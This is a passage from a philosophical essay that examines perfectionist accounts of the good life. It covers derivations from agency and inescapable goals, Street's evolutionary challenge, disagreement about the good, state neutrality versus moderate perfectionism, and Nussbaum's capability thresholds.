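Kant reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He asks what someone would will simply as a rational being, leaving aside her particular wants and circumstances. He rules out happiness, because its value depends on circumstances, and thinks rational nature remains. Since this reasoning doesn't depend on which person she is, she must value rational nature in everyone.

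The weakest step in Green's argument is the move from saying that choosing requires rational capacities to saying that we should aim at them. A football match needs a referee, but the players don't play to produce good refereeing. Kant's elimination has a related problem. It assumes that something will be left once every particular want is removed, but a purely rational being with no particular wants might have no reason to do anything.

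Having the capacity to respond to reasons is also different from using it. Brink stresses that responsibility requires only the capacity, because if it required responding well, nobody could be responsible for acting wrongly. But a man who spends his life on the sofa has this capacity too, and perfectionists want to say that he should do more with it. Brink could answer that anyone able to recognise reasons ought to act on the ones she has. But if those include reasons to learn music or look after a friend, Brink would be assuming these goods rather than justifying them.

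Agency by itself gives some support to deliberation and self-control, and to education and liberty as conditions for them. Green tries to add the good of other people. He argues that someone who plans her life looks for goods that last, but knows she will die. If she makes the good of her family and associates part of her own, that good can outlast her. Green eventually extends this concern to all of humanity. His argument supports something close to friendship, but he assumes that the self already has an interest in the good of others. Nearly all human beings may have this interest, but it doesn't follow from their being agents, since an agent without it could look for permanence in something else, such as a building with her name on it.

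Play, beauty and freedom from pain are even harder to explain on Green's account. It handles the case of the baby with colic no better than Bradford's account of pain did, because small children are not yet agents in Green's sense. Brink acknowledges the worry that an appeal to rational nature is "empty or incomplete". He thinks perfectionists can explain various goods that look non-perfectionist, but allows that they may end up as pluralists about the good, with agency as one important element.

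Green's own case also relied on a metaphysics that few philosophers now accept, in which individual minds are parts of a single eternal consciousness. In *Perfectionism and the Common Good*, a review of Brink's book on Green, Schultz quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was impressed by the ethical force of Green's main work on his first reading but could not put it together into a coherent whole on his second. Brink also finds the metaphysics problematic, but the argument from agency doesn't obviously need it.

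### Goals that nearly everyone has

Sher's approach could yield a longer list of goods. Green, as Gilabert points out, concentrates on deliberative agency, while Sher starts from several capacities whose built-in goals include understanding the world and acting for good reasons. Forming ties with other people is another natural candidate. Sher's argument needs two premises: that nearly everyone has these goals and can hardly avoid having them, and that achieving such a goal is good for the person who has it. Psychologists could test the first premise without deciding what a human being essentially is.

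The second premise is much more doubtful, because it isn't obvious why being unable to give up a goal should make it worth achieving. The best argument for it compares understanding with goals people can give up. Someone who fails at stamp collecting can decide that stamps don't matter and lose very little. She can't do the same with understanding, because if she asks herself whether to go on caring about what is true, she is already trying to find the true answer. So when she fails to understand something, she fails by a standard of her own that she can't give up.

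That explains why failure would matter to her, but it does not show that success is good. The philosopher David Enoch raised this difficulty against attempts to derive reasons from the aims of agency. He argued that even if people cannot stop playing a game, it does not follow that they have a reason to win. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day might be unable to keep himself from trying for checkmate, but he could still reasonably think that nothing important depends on the result.

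Some goals that are very hard to escape seem bad. Most people compare themselves with their neighbours and want to do better than them, and those who try to stop often can't. If being nearly inescapable were enough to make a goal good, having a bigger house than the people next door would be a good. Finnis thinks a desire can be universal and impossible to get rid of without its object being good. So although he reports that surveys of the anthropological literature found a concern for truth, friendship, play and religion in every human society, he uses the surveys only to remind readers of what might be worth pursuing.

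The word "nearly" also allows for exceptions. Suppose a man has no interest in close relationships. If friendship is still good for him, it can't be because he has it as a goal. If it isn't, Sher's goods depend on people's aims after all, and perfectionists wanted goods that hold whether or not people want them. Sher might reply that the man belongs to a kind whose members nearly all have the goal, but that would make the argument depend on human nature again.

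### Testing a list against cases

Philosophers who give up on deriving the goods usually rely on what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with judgements about particular cases and some general claims, and adjust both until they fit together. Suppose two women enjoy their lives equally and each believes she has close friends. The first is right, but the second woman's friends are actors paid by her family. Most people think the second woman is missing something, which supports listing friendship itself as a good, and not just the feeling of having friends. The method can also remove items from the list. Someone who thinks fame is good for people might consider a woman who is famous only because newspapers keep confusing her with a great surgeon. If her fame seems worthless, perhaps the good is achievement rather than fame.

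Reflective equilibrium needs some initial judgements that deserve trust. Two people who start from different judgements could each revise carefully and finish with different but stable lists of goods. The grass-counter could probably reach an equilibrium of her own if she cared about consistency and was willing to give up enough common opinions. She could use the method to work out which opinions those are, but it can't establish that her starting point was wrong.

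The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that many goods depend on social practices. Anyone who can see can look at birds, but Raz argues that a person can be a bird-watcher only in a society that recognises bird-watching, or something like it, as a leisure activity. Similarly, being a doctor involves not only curing people but also belonging to a profession with its own organisation and a recognised place in society. This dependence helps explain why lists of goods use such general terms. "Achievement" has to cover what a chess master does in one society and what someone who navigates by the stars does in another, and people can choose either life only if others have built up the practice.

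On Raz's view, social practices can make a good available, but the fact that people follow a practice doesn't make it good, and they need some other reason to think it is worth joining. Duelling had elaborate rules and considerable prestige, and it could still have been a stupid way to settle an argument. Raz's view complicates the case of the grass-counter. If ten thousand people took up grass-counting, with clubs, records and disputes about the rules, it would begin to look like bird-watching, and a life spent on it would be less clearly worthless.

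### Is a bare list arbitrary?

A critic could accept every item on a list of goods and still object that the list is arbitrary. Friendship, knowledge and achievement have little in common, and without a theory of human nature such as Hurka's, nothing seems to explain why these three are good and fame is not.

The usual reply, which is close to Bradford's answer to the "deep problem", is that every theory of value stops somewhere. A hedonist's list has one item, pleasure, and if she can say that pleasure just is good, the list theorist can say the same about friendship. Finnis makes the more general point that every field of enquiry has to end in principles not derived from anything else.

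This is a good reply to the demand for a further explanation, but it does less to answer the complaint that list theorists can't settle disputes about what belongs on the list. Finnis includes religion and Hurka leaves it out, and they share no deeper principle that would decide between them. Hedonists have more than one item to defend too, because they must justify not only including pleasure but also leaving out everything else, including the difference between real friends and paid actors. A theory isn't arbitrary just because its explanations stop at several points. A list would be arbitrary if its author had no reason for including one thing and not another, but a pair of cases like the two women supplies a reason, provided that people's judgements about such cases have some connection with what is really good.

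### Street's evolutionary argument

In a 2006 paper on what she called a "Darwinian dilemma", Sharon Street argued that realists have no good explanation for this connection. Realists, in her sense, believe that some truths about value hold independently of what anyone values. She began by observing that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People tend to think that survival is good, that they should look after their own children and that they should return favours. Creatures with these attitudes would generally leave more descendants than creatures without them. If humans had evolved more as lions did, she suggested, males might feel that circumstances required them to kill another male's offspring.

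She then asked how this influence relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, selection has pushed people's values in directions that have nothing to do with what is really valuable, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched the truths. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Careful reflection won't correct the error, because people assess each value by relying on their other values, and selection has influenced those too.

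Alternatively, a realist could say that selection favoured ancestors who perceived the truth about value, as it presumably favoured those who could perceive cliffs and predators. Street replied that this is a scientific hypothesis, and that another hypothesis explains our attitudes better. People who value their children feed and protect them, and so leave more descendants, whether or not the children have value independently of anyone's attitudes. Saying that the attitude is also true adds nothing to this explanation. Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of valuers. On her view, knowledge and friendship can still be good, but because of what people value.

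Street's argument directly challenges the self-evidence of Finnis's goods and the judgements that support an objective list. Finnis anticipated one version of this worry, pointing out that psychologists who trace curiosity to the sex drive still expect other people to judge their theory on the evidence, so the origins of a belief don't settle whether it is sound. But Street made a stronger claim, that the causes of our value judgements would have produced the same judgements whatever the independent truths were. Finnis also can't call her argument self-defeating, because she can value truth and think her paper worth writing. She denies only that truth would be valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes.

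The argument from agency is less exposed to Street's objection if its defenders hold that the demands exist only from the standpoint of an agent, as some of her Kantian opponents do. But Green thought that the value of self-realisation did not depend on anyone's desires, and Schultz notes that Brink has defended moral realism. If the value of rational agency is an independent fact, its defenders have to explain how people came to know it. Sher can avoid this problem by saying that goods depend on people's goals, since it then doesn't matter that evolution gave them those goals, but he faces it if he says that fulfilling inescapable goals is good regardless of what anyone values. Raz is in a similar position. He can trace the existence of bird-watching to human practices, but he still holds that some practices are better than others for reasons that don't depend on people's approval.

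Realists most often reply by looking for a third factor that explains both the attitudes and the truths. In Enoch's version, the third factor is that survival, or whatever selection "aims" at, is at least somewhat good. Selection leads creatures to value what promotes their survival, so if survival is good, many of the things they value will be good. Their attitudes then match the truths fairly often, even though neither produced the other.

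Street objects that replies of this kind assume a value judgement, that survival is good, when the reliability of value judgements is in dispute. Realists can answer that people also have to use their eyes to check their eyesight. They can also ask how Street knows that a match would be such a coincidence. Someone needs an idea of where Bermuda is to estimate how far off course the boat is, and Street likewise needs some beliefs about what is good to estimate how far evolution has led people astray.

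The third-factor reply probably shows that a realist can hold a consistent view of where her values came from. It gives no independent reason to believe in any particular good, and it fits some goods better than others. Health, freedom from injury and cooperation have clear links with survival, while understanding the early universe or enjoying a string quartet has much weaker ones. But natural selection can hardly have acted directly on opinions about string quartets, so Street's argument also has less force there. Realists would need to explain what else shaped those opinions and why it should have led towards the truth.

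### How specific a list?

The approaches differ a great deal in how many goods they can support, and in whether they give the grass-counter any reason to stop.

| Starting point | Goods it can support | What follows for the grass-counter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defeat | Some truths, perhaps only as a means | Nothing, since she already cares about one truth a great deal |
| Agency | Deliberation and self-control, with education and liberty as conditions | Little, since she chose her project knowingly and has kept to it |
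| Near-inescapable goals | Understanding, acting for good reasons and probably some close relationships | She neglects other people and most of what she could understand, though her count is true |
| Self-evidence, or judgements about cases | A list as long as Finnis's or Hurka's | Her life lacks friendship and significant achievement |

Finnis's seven goods belong in the last row, because his self-defeat argument covers only knowledge. His method for the other six is close to reflective equilibrium, since both involve asking whether a candidate seems good for its own sake. Only this method produces a list that includes play and beauty, and it relies most heavily on the judgements that Street questioned. Starting from agency or near-inescapable goals requires fewer of these judgements, but it still requires at least one judgement about value and produces a shorter, vaguer list.

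## Does disagreement about the good defeat the case for one conception?

The longer lists of goods depend on judgements about particular lives, and people judge lives differently. This disagreement creates three problems for perfectionists. First, people want different things. Second, even well-informed people who think carefully disagree about what is worth wanting. Third, even if one of their conclusions is true, a government may have no right to act on it while reasonable citizens reject it. A perfectionist could solve the first two problems without solving the third.

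### What people want

Economists have tried to measure how far people's desires differ. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) report on 126 "aspects" of well-being selected from more than 2,000. The aspects range from children's health to having one's accomplishments remembered after death. Respondents in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rated their own level of each aspect over the past year from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes in pairs of aspects. For example, a respondent who chooses 4 extra points of health over 5 extra points of financial security values a point of health at least 1.25 times as much as a point of security. The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people.

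Aspects involving family, money and health ranked highest. To parents, one point of "Your children's health" was worth about 67 points of an average aspect, while a point of satisfaction with one's own life was worth only about two. Status ranked near the bottom, but so did feeling generous (107th of 126) and doing one's duty (103rd). People may have given answers that made them look good, so Benjamin and colleagues asked which desires someone might play down for fear of looking bad. The replies explained about 15% of the variation between aspects.

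Individuals differed greatly, but the averages were very similar for men and women, richer and poorer people, and more and less educated people. A few differences followed political lines. Democrats cared more about women being treated fairly, and Republicans cared more about their culture and traditions being honoured.

These numbers measure how much people want a little *more* of something, which depends on how much they already have. A healthy woman and a sick one could agree about how good health is and still choose differently. For many aspects, people with lower levels did value improvements more. So some of the variation between individuals isn't disagreement about the good, and duty may rank low partly because respondents think they already do theirs. The high rank of financial security is also hard to interpret. None of the philosophers list it, probably because they think of it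 as a means to other things.

We can't tell from an American sample whether people elsewhere have the same priorities. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) analysed two international surveys, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and the other of 12,819 people in 49. Participants said how satisfied with life an ideal person would be. The ideal tended to be higher in richer, more individualistic, more educated and more democratic countries, even after allowing for people's actual satisfaction. Latin Americans and north-west Europeans were both comparatively satisfied, but Latin Americans set a lower ideal. This is evidence against the view that everyone aims for maximum happiness, but it isn't a problem for most perfectionists, who never thought happiness was the only good.

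Surveys like these bear directly on what is good for the respondents if you are a desire theorist, but for a perfectionist they are at most indirect evidence. Nearly all parents want their children to be healthy, but as Street argued, natural selection would have produced that desire whatever the truth about value. Disagreement is equally indirect evidence, since people could fail to want something good because they have never tried it or have false beliefs about it. Still, perfectionists who rely on people's judgements can't ignore desires entirely. If hardly anyone in any society wanted a supposed good, even after long experience of it, that would be a reason to doubt that it belonged on the list.

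### Would full information make desires converge?

If many desires rest on mistakes, people might agree more once they knew the facts. Informed desire theories already define a person's good by the desires she would have if she knew them. On the versions Norlin (1995) describes, she must grasp the lives open to her in imagination as well as intellectually.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith considered what agents would desire if their desires were corrected. These agents have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones and deliberate correctly, which includes trying to make their desires coherent. Smith argued that there is reason to expect them to converge on the same desires, and that without convergence nobody would have any normative reasons to act.

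If the desires of rational agents would converge, how interesting that is depends on how specific the shared desires would be. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, contrasts two people who both want to listen to music with two who both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but we can't tell from that which life is good. At the other extreme, it is hard to believe that full information would make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

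Smith answered by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Someone who likes beer can agree that if she preferred wine, she would have a reason to go to the wine bar. She and a wine drinker then agree about what to do in each set of circumstances. Ideals are harder to treat this way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard was willing to eat spinach if he came to like it, but he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Sobel points out that full convergence would require people to agree both on which preferences are ideals and on the ideals themselves, including personal ideals that people don't expect others to share. Some people, for instance, want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion.

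Learning more might even drive people further apart. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, imagines two people who differ slightly over how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn the facts and make their desires more coherent, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire. Hubin also thinks the same set of desires could often be made coherent in two equally good ways, so even people who started identical might end up wanting different things. And he doubts that any amount of information would reconcile someone who wants others to flourish, for its own sake, with someone who wants them to suffer.

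Hubin adds that if real people did converge, this might be because they are human and not because they are rational. Such convergence would not support Smith's claim, which covers every possible rational agent. It might help a human-nature perfectionist, who needs only a good that human beings share. But she would still have to explain why what humans tend to want is good for them, and this was the weak point of the derivations from human nature.

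Even perfect agreement might not show what is good *for* people. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire if fully informed does not match what we intuitively count as part of our well-being. For example, everyone might want a stranger on another continent to recover from an illness, but her recovery would not usually make their lives better.

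Smith thought that a failure to converge would leave everyone without reasons, but Sobel sees nothing wrong with his own optional projects giving reasons to him and not to others. Perfectionists have less at stake, because they never based the goods on desire. They lose a possible way of persuading people who disagree with them. The grass-counter already knows all her options, so a perfectionist can't tell her that more information would change her mind.

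### When careful people disagree

People who disagree about the good want different things, but they also hold conflicting beliefs about which ways of living are better. At most one of two contradictory beliefs can be true. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls tried to explain why such disagreement persists among people who reason well and in good faith. He called the causes the "burdens of judgement".

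Two sisters could go on disagreeing about whether joining an enclosed convent is a good way to live even if neither is ignorant, selfish or careless. The evidence about how nuns fare is mixed and hard to assess. The sisters may agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. They have to apply vague concepts, such as a fulfilled life, to a borderline case. If one has raised four children and the other has spent twenty years working in a hospice, their experience affects what strikes them as important. There are serious considerations on both sides. And no life or society can include every value, so choosing some means giving up others.

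Rawls concluded that free institutions will always produce disagreement of this kind, which he called "reasonable pluralism". He did not conclude that no view about the good is true or that nobody can justifiably hold one. But his explanation suggests a sceptical argument. If the sisters are equally intelligent and well informed, why should either trust her own judgement over the other's? The philosopher David Christensen discussed a simpler case, in which two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. The friends are normally equally reliable, so each should become much less confident until they have checked.

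Perfectionists can point out that the friends know each other's record at arithmetic and could use a calculator, while no similar record or test shows who is good at judging lives. But this doesn't help them much, because the lack of an independent check also gives them a reason to doubt their own judgment. If a perfectionist assumes that anyone who rejects her list of goods must be a poor judge, she can dismiss every critic.

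It is more promising for a defender of one conception of the good to accept that disagreement should make her less confident but deny that she must give up her view. A historian can have good reason to favour one explanation of a war even though other competent historians reject it. A rule against holding any belief that competent people dispute would also forbid believing the rule itself, because competent philosophers dispute it. Disagreement is one piece of evidence among others, and how much it should lower someone's confidence depends on the strength of her other reasons.

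The burdens of judgement also affect some claims about the good more than others, because several of them concern how to weigh values against each other. The sisters may agree that friendship, devotion and understanding are good but disagree about whether a life with more of one makes up for less of another. Finnis and Hurka both include knowledge and friendship, but they disagree about religion and pleasure. So disagreement makes it hard to justify a complete ranking of lives, but it does less damage to the case for a short list of goods.

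### What a neutral state would do

It might still be wrong for a state to act on even a short list of goods if some citizens reject it. Defenders of state neutrality think so, but they disagree about what neutrality requires. Tahzib (2019) distinguishes several versions of neutrality in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*.

Neutrality of consequences forbids policies that make one way of life more successful than another. Subsidizing only Christianity would violate it, but nearly every law helps some ways of life more than others, so nearly everyone in the debate rejects this kind of neutrality. Neutrality of intention restricts what officials may aim at, and neutrality of justification restricts the reasons that may support a policy. A council might fund an orchestra because its members think music improves people's lives, but also be able to defend the grant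 by the tourism income it brings. The policy then has a neutral justification, although the members' intention is not neutral. Most recent writers focus on justification. Tahzib, a perfectionist, thinks neutrality is a matter of degree that involves consequences, intentions and justifications together.

Philosophers also disagree about the principle's scope. Rawls applied it to constitutional matters and basic questions of justice, so it may not apply to the orchestra's grant. The philosopher Gerald Gaus applied it to every political decision. Others require neutrality only between ideals that are equally worth pursuing, which many perfectionists could accept.

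### Respect and equal status

Many neutralists base their view on respect for persons, and Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, thinks Gaus explained better than most of them how one leads to the other. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Coercing people is wrong unless someone can justify it morally.
2. People are free and equal, so nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral authority.
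3. A justification must therefore be one that the people being coerced could accept by their own standards, if they were rational and reflective.
4. So a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it.

Gaus applied this to smoking. Everyone may agree that health is good, but people disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage. Some therefore have no conclusive reason to accept anti-smoking policies, which makes the policies unjustified. Paying for persuasion instead of prohibiting things doesn't avoid the problem, because the money comes from taxes and taxation is coercive.

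Step 3 is open to question. A council that stops a man building on a flood plain does not disrespect him by relying on evidence of flooding that he rejects. Gaus could reply that a rational and reflective person would accept the evidence. But if the test discounts mistakes about rivers, a perfectionist will ask why it doesn't also discount mistakes about what is worth doing. Gaus needs to say that someone can reason well from her own values and still reject the perfectionist's goods. Hubin's examples make this plausible, though they don't show that her starting values are correct.

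Step 4 also threatens much more than perfectionism. Drivers all value safety and speed but rank them differently, so it is hard to see how every driver could have a conclusive reason to accept any particular speed limit. Gaus later allowed a fair procedure to choose among laws that everyone would prefer to having no law on the subject. Mang thinks that some perfectionist policies might pass this test in some societies, but that most would fail it in most societies.

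Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that a state can be paternalistic without coercing anyone. Suppose a state subsidises opera to improve people's lives. It could have left the money with citizens and let them buy tickets. If it thinks they would have spent the money on something worse, it is acting on a low opinion of their ability to run their own lives. Quong counts this as paternalism even though nobody has to go to the opera. He thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because it conflicts with citizens' status as free and equal people, each able to form and pursue a conception of the good.

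A perfectionist can reply that the state need not have a low opinion of anyone. An opera house needs thousands of contributors, and many people who would like one won't pay unless they know that others will. Quong could answer that the state is then only helping people get what they already want, which a neutral state could do too. But some citizens have never heard an opera and have no view of it. Keeping opera available gives them a chance to find out whether they care for it, and thinking that someone can't choose what she has never come across doesn't insult her. The reply works less well for campaigns aimed at people who know the alternatives and have chosen the one the state considers worse.

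### People disagree about justice too

Neutralists want the state to enforce justice, but people disagree about justice as well as about the good. Why may a state act on contested judgements about fair taxation or criminal punishment, but not on contested judgements about what makes a life worthwhile? McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism*, calls this the asymmetry objection. He opposes perfectionism but thinks earlier attempts to answer the objection fail.

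Brian Barry argued from scepticism that the state should not act on any conception of the good, because there is reason to doubt that anyone can know such a conception to be true. McDevitt replies that we have similar reasons to doubt judgements about justice. If these doubts are strong enough to rule out an arts policy, they may rule out a tax policy too.

Baltzly (2009), in *Diversity, Modesty, Liberty*, explains the difference by what is at stake. Many believers think that whether they are saved or damned depends on answering the question of how to live correctly, and disputes about economics or even justice rarely matter to them as much. This is a good reason to keep the state out of religion but a poor one to keep it out of opera, since few people think their salvation depends on opera. Baltzly excludes everyday disputes, such as whether to spend a budget surplus on a theatre or a swimming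 pool, from the disagreements he has in mind. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022), contemporary perfectionists generally want the state to do things like pay for museums, public libraries and nature conservation, not promote a religious doctrine.

Quong answers that disagreements about justice and disagreements about the good have different structures. He assumes that reasonable citizens all think of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. When they disagree about inheritance tax, both sides appeal to fairness and equal opportunity but differ over what these require. The losing side can see that the decision rests on reasons it also accepts. Disagreements about the good may lack this common ground. Someone who thinks the best life is obedience to God and someone who thinks it is free self-creation may share no standard for settling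 the question.

Real people often disagree about the foundations of justice. A libertarian who thinks taxation is theft doesn't share a socialist's starting point. Quong can leave such people out because he is asking what citizens who accept the basic ideals of a liberal society could justify to one another. McDevitt objects that this idealised picture of citizens cannot be vindicated. The contrast between disagreement about justice and disagreement about the good is also less sharp than Quong needs. Two members of a council's arts committee may share many standards and disagree only about whether the orchestra or the youth theatre meets them better.

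Tahzib uses Quong's method to defend perfectionism. He accepts that the state must justify what it does to all reasonable citizens, because he thinks this makes a valuable kind of civic friendship possible. But he denies that this requirement prevents the state from promoting the good life, which he thinks it has a duty to do. In his later book *A Perfectionist Theory of Justice* (2022), he describes reasonable citizens as committed to both fair cooperation and a fair striving for human excellence. If citizens share that second commitment, a policy that promotes excellence can rest on reasons they all accept, even when they disagree about the details.

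Plenty of decent people don't think of society as striving for excellence, and it seems harsh to call them unreasonable. But Tahzib can reply that Quong treats libertarians in much the same way. Each theory gets its result largely from its description of reasonable citizens, so a neutralist needs a further argument for including fairness in that description but not excellence. The best argument may be that people can live together peacefully without sharing an ideal of excellence, but can't cooperate for long on terms that many of them consider unfair. That would justify giving justice priority when the two conflict, but it wouldn't show that a state with a just constitution and money to spare must ignore excellence.

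### Moderate perfectionism

Moderate perfectionists try to rely only on judgements that hardly anyone could reasonably reject. The political theorist Joseph Chan proposed the view in 2000. As Mang explains it, Chan thinks the state can appeal to specific judgements about what is good without adopting a whole doctrine about how to live. These judgements concern "agency goods", meaning virtues and dispositions such as courage and practical wisdom, and "prudential goods", such as friendship and the experience of beauty. The state can also judge that a way of life is impoverished because it contains very little of either. Simon Caney's example is a life of long hours spent repeating one monotonous task. The state can make all these judgements without an official ranking of goods.

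A moderate perfectionist state also uses moderate measures, offering subsidies and information and mostly avoiding prohibitions. Mang thinks most coercive measures are less effective and often counterproductive. This would be especially true if, as some philosophers hold, a good benefits only people who endorse it.

Mang thinks Chan's version overlooks possible exceptions. A hermit might be better off without close relationships, and hard drugs may have enriched the lives of a few novelists or rock musicians. Mang therefore claims only that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people", and that hard-drug addiction harms most, if not all, people. These are still judgements about value, not reports of opinion, so a poll couldn't refute them. Mang thinks the qualified judgements are beyond reasonable doubt.

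McDevitt's own argument against perfectionism is that people could agree on justice as a set of constraints, but not on anything that includes judgements about the good, because such judgements depend on metaphysical commitments. Mang's examples count against this, since no one needs a theory of the soul to see that heroin addiction ruins most addicts' lives. Mang's arguments for relationships are just as ordinary. Friends relieve loneliness and help with difficult projects, and people care about them for their own sake. A hedonist, a desire theorist and a perfectionist could all accept that relationships contribute to a good life and disagree only about why. The judgement is therefore easier to defend in public, and a state could act on it without settling whether perfectionism is true as a theory of value.

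The qualification doesn't help the hermit, who still pays taxes towards other people's community centres. Mang answers that citizens should assess a state's perfectionist policies together instead of one at a time. If the state supports many valuable ways of life, one policy may do nothing for the hermit while another protects his forest. The only coercion involved is taxation, which Mang thinks the benefit to citizens' welfare can justify. This is reasonable if the range of policies is wide. Someone whose interests the state never supports would still have a complaint, though Mang could say the same of a childless taxpayer who helps to pay for schools.

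Gaus's point about smoking is harder to answer, because agreement on what is good doesn't settle how much a government should spend on each good. Citizens who all value music and wilderness may still disagree about whether to build a concert hall or extend a national park. Moderate perfectionists can leave such decisions to a democratic vote, as neutralists do when citizens agree on the principles of justice but not on the rate of income tax.

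The larger difficulty is that the safest judgements support few policies that a neutralist would reject. Respondents to the American survey put family, money and health first, but a neutral state can already promote health and financial security, because they are useful in almost any life. Mang disagrees with neutralists most clearly over policies such as funding the arts to improve people's lives. Mang believes that art contributes to the good life of most people and that we should accept this judgement too, but defends in detail only the judgements about relationships and drugs.

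## Can a perfectionist accept many different good lives?

Few if any of today's political perfectionists think that one way of life is best, as Lowry (2011) points out in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*. Most would happily say that a nun in an enclosed convent and a mother of four can both be living well. Plato and Aristotle, however, thought that the best human life was the philosopher's, and that other lives were worth leading to the extent that they came close to it. Many people still think of perfectionism this way. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* describes it roughly as the idea that one way of life is objectively best, and early defenders of state neutrality often had such a view in mind.

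Some lives are harder to judge. Haybron (2023) describes Andreas, a guitar-maker who is seventy-four and dying. He has no regrets about his professional achievements and has had close, loving relationships. But he has rarely been happy, and he wonders whether devotion to his craft made him pass up a more well-rounded life.

### Two kinds of "or"

A perfectionist who wants to count many lives as good can adopt a disjunctive account, on which any one of several conditions is enough.

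Some disjunctive accounts, such as Hurka's mixed account, are about grounds, the reasons things are good. On these accounts, a thing may be good because it develops human nature or for some other reason. Building a guitar could be good because it exercises practical rationality, while Bertie Wooster's afternoon of throwing cards into a hat could be good because he enjoyed it.

On other disjunctive accounts, any one of several combinations of goods is enough to make a whole life good. One such combination might be great achievement and close friendship, and another might be friendship, wide knowledge and a lot of fun.

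A philosopher can hold that several things make a life good without holding that many different lives are equally good, or the reverse. A hedonist thinks only pleasure makes a life good, but may think that many ways of life are equally pleasant. Someone else might recognise three such goods and still think that only one life, with the right amount of each, is best.

Anyone who accepts several grounds must also say how they interact. Gilabert describes two possibilities. Perfectionist goods might take precedence in any conflict, so that a pleasure adds nothing to someone's well-being if it reduces her self-determination. Or they might be one factor among several, so that a large enough pleasure could outweigh a loss of self-determination.

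A conjunctive account of good lives requires enough of every good. Suppose Andreas scores 9 for achievement, 6 for friendship and 2 for pleasure, and that 4 is enough of any of them. He has had a good life if it needs enough of only two of these goods, but not on the conjunctive account, where more achievement would not have made up for too little pleasure.

### Nussbaum's thresholds

Nussbaum's theory of justice is conjunctive, because a just society must bring every citizen above a threshold in all ten of her central capabilities. In her view, a government can't make up for a shortfall in one capability by providing more of another or by handing out money. A woman whose government restricts her religion has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure. Nussbaum's earlier article *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* likewise argues that a society that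 neglects one capability to promote the others gives its citizens less than it owes them.

The kind of threshold depends on the capability. For voting and religious freedom, Nussbaum thinks only equality is enough, since giving women half as many votes as men would insult them however many votes they had. For housing, an ample minimum may be enough. Each nation sets the exact levels, within limits, and may interpret a capability in light of its own history, so a rule on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States.

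This list is demanding for governments but much less so for citizens, because it covers what people are *able* to do. The American Amish can support everyone's right to vote while believing it would be wrong to vote themselves. Play is also on the list, but if Andreas had plenty of opportunities for recreation and stayed in his workshop, his government has not failed him. (Nussbaum makes exceptions for children, whom the state may require to go to school, and for respectful treatment, which a government must not let anyone sell.) So a conjunctive account of what governments owe people is compatible with a disjunctive account of good lives.

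Gilabert considers his account similar to Nussbaum's, but his is disjunctive. He lists valuable capacities and assumes that no individual needs to have them all. The two accounts differ on how to treat people with severe cognitive disabilities. Nussbaum wants them to have the same capabilities as everyone else, if necessary through a surrogate who might, for example, vote on their behalf. Gilabert would start from the capacities the person does have, such as sentience, and ask how she can develop and exercise those. His approach seems better as an account of well-being, since it is hard to see how someone's life goes better for her because another person votes in her name. But Nussbaum is concerned with equal citizenship, which a surrogate's vote might still express.

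A conjunctive theory faces a problem when a society can't meet every requirement at once. Nussbaum calls such situations tragic, because every available choice wrongs someone. The parents in Gujarat who keep a child out of school so that the family can eat face such a choice. Nussbaum thinks some tragic choices can still be ranked. In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles commits a horrible wrong by choosing to kill his brother, but the alternative, the destruction of the whole city, is clearly worse.

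Nussbaum advises looking for a way to prevent the choice from arising. The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the wages children lost by attending. The programme almost eliminated illiteracy in the state, and India's Supreme Court later required all government schools to provide a midday meal.

In *Nussbaum*, the utilitarian Mark Stein objects that Nussbaum's thresholds would require enormous spending on people who would benefit very little. He also complains that she takes no principled position on conflicts between people who are all below a threshold, even when one option would do far more good than the other. The second complaint is stronger, because a minister who can afford either a clinic or a school this year can't wait for an ingenious solution. Nussbaum says governments should move people closer to the thresholds in the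 meantime, for instance by providing primary schooling for all before secondary schooling, but the minister still can't tell from this whether to build the clinic or the school.

The philosopher Rutger Claassen shortens the list to one central capability, "navigational agency", with other capabilities mattering as means to it. Navigational agents can choose which social practices to take part in and settle conflicts between those practices for themselves. This leaves a lot of room for different lives. But Liberal Currents argues that members of a historically oppressed group might all have this agency yet be poorer and less healthy than everyone else, and that Claassen's theory would give no reason to object. A short list avoids some conflicts by leaving out things that people have reason to care about.

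### One ideal, many lives

Even a perfectionist who believes in a single ideal can recommend different lives to different people. If the best life is the one that most develops a person's nature, someone with a good ear may do best as a musician, and someone with a talent for proofs as a mathematician. Two people who both choose sport may be suited to different sports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can reasonably strike different balances between developing themselves and helping others develop.

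According to *Individualistic Perfectionism and Human Nature*, Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen hold that everyone who flourishes must have certain generic goods and virtues, but that the weight of each depends on the individual's nature and circumstances. On this view, Andreas could be right to give craftsmanship a much larger place in his life than his neighbours do, but not to go without friendship.

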